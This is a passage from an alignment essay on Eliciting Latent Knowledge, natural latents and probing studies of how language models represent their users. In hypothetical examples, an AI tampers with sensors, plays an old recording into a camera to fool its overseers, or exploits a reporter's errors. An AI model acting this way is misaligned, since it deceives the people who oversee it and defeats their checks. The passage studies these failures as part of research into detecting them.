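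One of the contributors agreed that recognising the operator would work roughly like this, but replied that the formula reduces how much designers need to understand. They need only a way to list candidate computations, perhaps by trying different subnetworks, and don't have to know what a preference looks like inside a network. The competence measure g would pick out the candidates that behave like agents, even if most of the others were useless. The measure should also work if the AI represented people in a way no human would recognise, because it depends on what a computation achieves, not how it is built.

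This answer is reasonable, but it moves the difficulty to the list of candidates. A network with only 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹ subnetworks, and the contributor accepted that nobody could search such spaces directly. The commenter's shortcut has a different weakness, because many patterns become active when the operator is on camera, including ones for a face, a voice and "whoever is at the screen". These patterns are usually active together, so watching the network during ordinary conversations wouldn't show which of them follows the operator when someone else sits down.

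### What the model knows and what people would believe

Designers could also train the network to answer questions about the person. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why the answers might be misleading. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecasts, and the AI searches for actions whose forecasts they would like. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for the tampering somewhere to forecast the picture correctly.

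*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the ones a person uses. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's position and checks which description fits. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video.

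The same two reporters could answer a question about the AI's user, such as "Is the user at the keyboard?"

| What is happening | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is typing | The user | Yes | Yes |
| The chair is empty | An empty chair | No | No |
| The AI is feeding an old recording to the camera | The user | No | Yes |

People can label the first two cases reliably, but the reporters give the same answers in both, so the training data can't distinguish between the reporters. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes. An AI that relied on a human simulator to protect its user would protect whatever looked like the user to a human, even if it wasn't the user.

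Extra cameras would make the trick harder, and Christiano and colleagues think careful designers should install them. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, without relying on having more sensors than an AI can fool. They find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already represents what is going on, but they have no argument that it must. In their test case, the predictor and the person both use a tidy set of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

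### The argument over automatic translation

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could find an honest reporter and guarantee that it is safe. They consider a method that takes a predictor and a limited set of easy cases with correct human labels, then returns a reporter. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

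The designers could repeat such a method, each time adding the newly answered cases to the easy set and training another predictor. Each reporter is always right when it answers "yes", so a group that answers "yes" whenever any member does is also always right when it answers "yes". If the designers can find a suitable predictor in every round, they should be able to continue until the process answers every case correctly.

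The doubters think this result is too good to be true, because some of those cases depend on values. In their example, an AI operates on a pet dog and turns its whole body into a mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog looks perfectly healthy but soon starves, because it can't digest any food on Earth. If a diamond were mirror-imaged in the same way, its owner would lose nothing. Whether the old description still applies after the change therefore depends on what people value in dogs and diamonds. The easy set contained only factual questions, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned this.

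One reply is that the reporter could answer "unclear" in such cases. A planner could then avoid them and aim for futures in which the diamond or the dog is unambiguously fine. Another reply is that the argument assumes, with little reason, that a suitable predictor exists in every round, even for cases where the question has no clear meaning. Without this assumption, the process might stop after covering the clear cases.

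The doubters answer that knowing where to stop also requires knowledge of values. For example, an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to mark the operation as doubtful. But the doubters haven't turned the argument into a proof of impossibility or shown that the repeated process would reach the point where it answers everything.

The argument also concerns only a method with a perfect safety guarantee. Designers could settle for a reporter that is usually right, but an AI that searches for plans the reporter approves of would then have the same incentive to find the reporter's errors as it had with Taylor's ontology mapping. The user at the keyboard is mostly a clear case, but whether someone is still the same user becomes much less clear once an AI can drug or copy people.

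### When one model's concepts carry over to another

A mathematical result gives some reason to expect that parts of the translation exist. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

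Their answer uses two conditions:

- *Mediation* means that the latent variable explains everything the two observations have in common. Once you know its value, one observation tells you nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy* means that you can work out the latent variable from either observation alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly qualifies. You can measure it in any reasonably large part of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed motion of molecules in one part gives you almost no information about the motion of those in another part some distance away.

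The underlying theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. Information that appears in both observations has to pass through the mediator, so the mediator must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a mediator because the flips are independent once you know it. The more frequent side is nearly redundant because it is usually the same in both batches.

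The match isn't perfect, since a nearly fair coin may land mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. If you know all the flips in one batch, your average uncertainty about the more frequent side in the other is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem allows for such errors, and guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more frequent side. A coin with a bias of 0.55 lands mostly heads in about 99.9 per cent of batches, so knowing its bias leaves almost no uncertainty. A coin with a bias of 0.51 does so in only about 73 per cent.

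Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's variables each mediate between the observations. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. Redundancy is enough because of the theorem about mediators. It is necessary because Bob might use the whole first observation as his latent variable, or the whole second one, so Alice's variable has to be readable from each of them alone.

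*Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents these conditions as a way to connect a network's internal variables with a person's concepts. Suppose the two observations are recordings of the flat from different weeks. If the person's tidiness shows clearly in each recording and explains everything the weeks have in common, it is a natural latent. Any network that makes the same predictions and has a variable that explains what the weeks have in common must then contain the information about tidiness, even if its designers never mentioned it.

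These conditions are hard to meet. The weeks also have the flatmate, the cat and the season in common, so tidiness alone wouldn't mediate between them. The assumption that the network and the person make the same predictions fails if the network predicts the second week better. Some things that people care about leave no trace in either recording, such as whether the person would mind dust under a rug they never lift. These things don't meet the redundancy condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

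The theorem also doesn't show where in the network to look. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which word refers to which natural latent. It is also unclear how often natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a looser, partly random kind of natural latent approximately exists, the kind in the theorem exists too. In an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they reported a fatal flaw in this proof and said the problem is still open.

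### What language models represent about their users

Experiments can show whether existing networks contain a usable concept of a person. For designers to rely on the concept, researchers should be able to read it out of the network, the network's behaviour should depend on it, and it should stay correct in situations unlike those in the training data.

Language models are a convenient place to start, because they infer a lot about the people who write to them. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about essay writers from the text alone. It did not show whether anyone could find those inferences inside the model. In 2024, Chen and colleagues looked inside a chat version of Llama 2 with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. Their probes identified a user's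 age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with an accuracy of 0.94 to 0.98.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked this result by asking how well a classifier could do without looking inside the model at all. A classifier that only counted short runs of text in the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Garg calls this the *floor* and measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

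(probe's score − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the floor is 0.95 and the probe scores 0.96, the probe covers only a fifth of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read these attributes, and every score was within the margin of error of the floor. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so it was easy to infer from the words. The model may still represent its users, but these scores can't establish that it does.

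Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used natural conversations and tried to change the model's beliefs as well as read them. They chose 13 attributes, including income, mood and whether the user means well. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. The probabilities it assigns to the answers count as its beliefs.
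2. Take the model's internal activity at the end of the conversation and compress it into a list of 128 numbers.
3. Add this list, through a second learned conversion, to the internal activity of a copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation.
4. Ask the copy the same questions, and adjust both conversions until its answers match the original's.

The copy gets all its information about the user from the list, so the list has to contain the model's beliefs. Holmov and colleagues trained it on about 50,000 conversations and prompts for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also trained ordinary probes on prompts to which they had added a direct or stereotypical clue about the user. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

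| Probe | Tested on | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on inserted clues | Inserted clues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trained on inserted clues | Natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Trained on the 128 numbers | Inserted clues | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Trained on the 128 numbers | Natural conversations | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The probes trained on inserted clues scored almost perfectly on prompts with such clues but much worse on prompts without them. A designer who had tested a probe only on prompts with clues would have greatly overestimated how well it would work on a real user.

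To change a belief, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average list for one kind of user from the average for another and added the difference to the model's activity. In Llama, this changed 78 per cent of the answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21 per cent for a similar change to the raw activity, made without the compressed list, and 13 per cent for a random change of the same size. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. The change also affected what the model wrote. When they changed the user's inferred income from middle to low, the model recommended cheaper trips. When they shifted Llama's belief about the user's intentions from hostile towards harmless, it refused the same requests less often.

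These results are good evidence that the models' beliefs about their users affect how the models behave. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, came to a similar conclusion with a different method, training a decoder to report a model's beliefs about its user from the model's internal activity. The decoder did better than asking the model directly, and it predicted how the model would behave after the researchers edited its internals.

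The edits were not very precise, however. On average, Llama's answers about each of the other 12 attributes also changed 37 per cent of the time. Some of these changes may reflect related beliefs, but such imprecision would be a serious problem for the Agentometer, which has to replace one person's policy while leaving the rest of the world model unchanged.

Holmov and colleagues also found that the three models represent users in partly similar ways. After they rotated one model's lists to line up with another's, the second model adopted the first one's belief in 53 to 54 per cent of cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30 per cent after a random rotation. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's expectation that different minds will converge on some of the same concepts, although three language models of similar size cover a narrow range of minds.

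### Beliefs that are wrong or incomplete

None of this shows that the beliefs are true. Holmov and colleagues used the model's own answers as the standard, so if a model wrongly takes a student for a banker, the method succeeds by recovering "banker". That suits their purpose of finding out what a model believes, but an AI that serves its user needs the facts. When it has little evidence, it may assume a stereotypical user. In all three models, the average list described a middle-income man from Europe, though the models were confident only that he meant no harm.

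The 13 attributes also leave out much of what a value learner needs. Income and mood are weak evidence of what a person wants, and none of the attributes concerns what the person believes about a particular fact. To interpret the person's praise for a clean floor, the AI has to represent both the dust under the rug and the person's ignorance of it. Chat software also labels which messages come from the user, much as the vacuum log labeled which entries were the person's commands. If the flatmate takes over the keyboard, the labels stay the same, and the model may represent the switch as just a change in the user's mood.

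The best evidence that a concept can carry over to new material comes from another part of Garg's study. It used probes that tell true statements from false ones, a method from earlier research. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger still scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish and English translations. Counting runs of text did no better than chance on this test, so the probes closed about 94 per cent of the gap between chance and a perfect score.

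That result is impressive, but people know which number is larger and can look up a translation, so a probe that had found "what people would say is true" would score just as well as one that had found the truth. The test can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

Concepts that work in today's models may also not survive in more capable ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that an AI that has learned everyday concepts such as "person" or "chair" will keep them in roughly human form, because there may be no better way to recognise such things, but that concepts in physics and mathematics will change much more. In its worst case, an AI revises its ontology so deeply that it no longer believes in human beings as a category, and then does something catastrophic under a safety rule that refers to them.

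Researchers could test part of this by staging the example of the user at the keyboard. They would train a reporter on ordinary footage labelled by people unaware of any tampering, then secretly play a recording into the camera, while making sure the predictor had enough other evidence to detect it. A reporter that answered "no" would be using the predictor's information, at least for this trick. The experiment would work only for tricks that people can think of and set up, and a more capable AI could find others.
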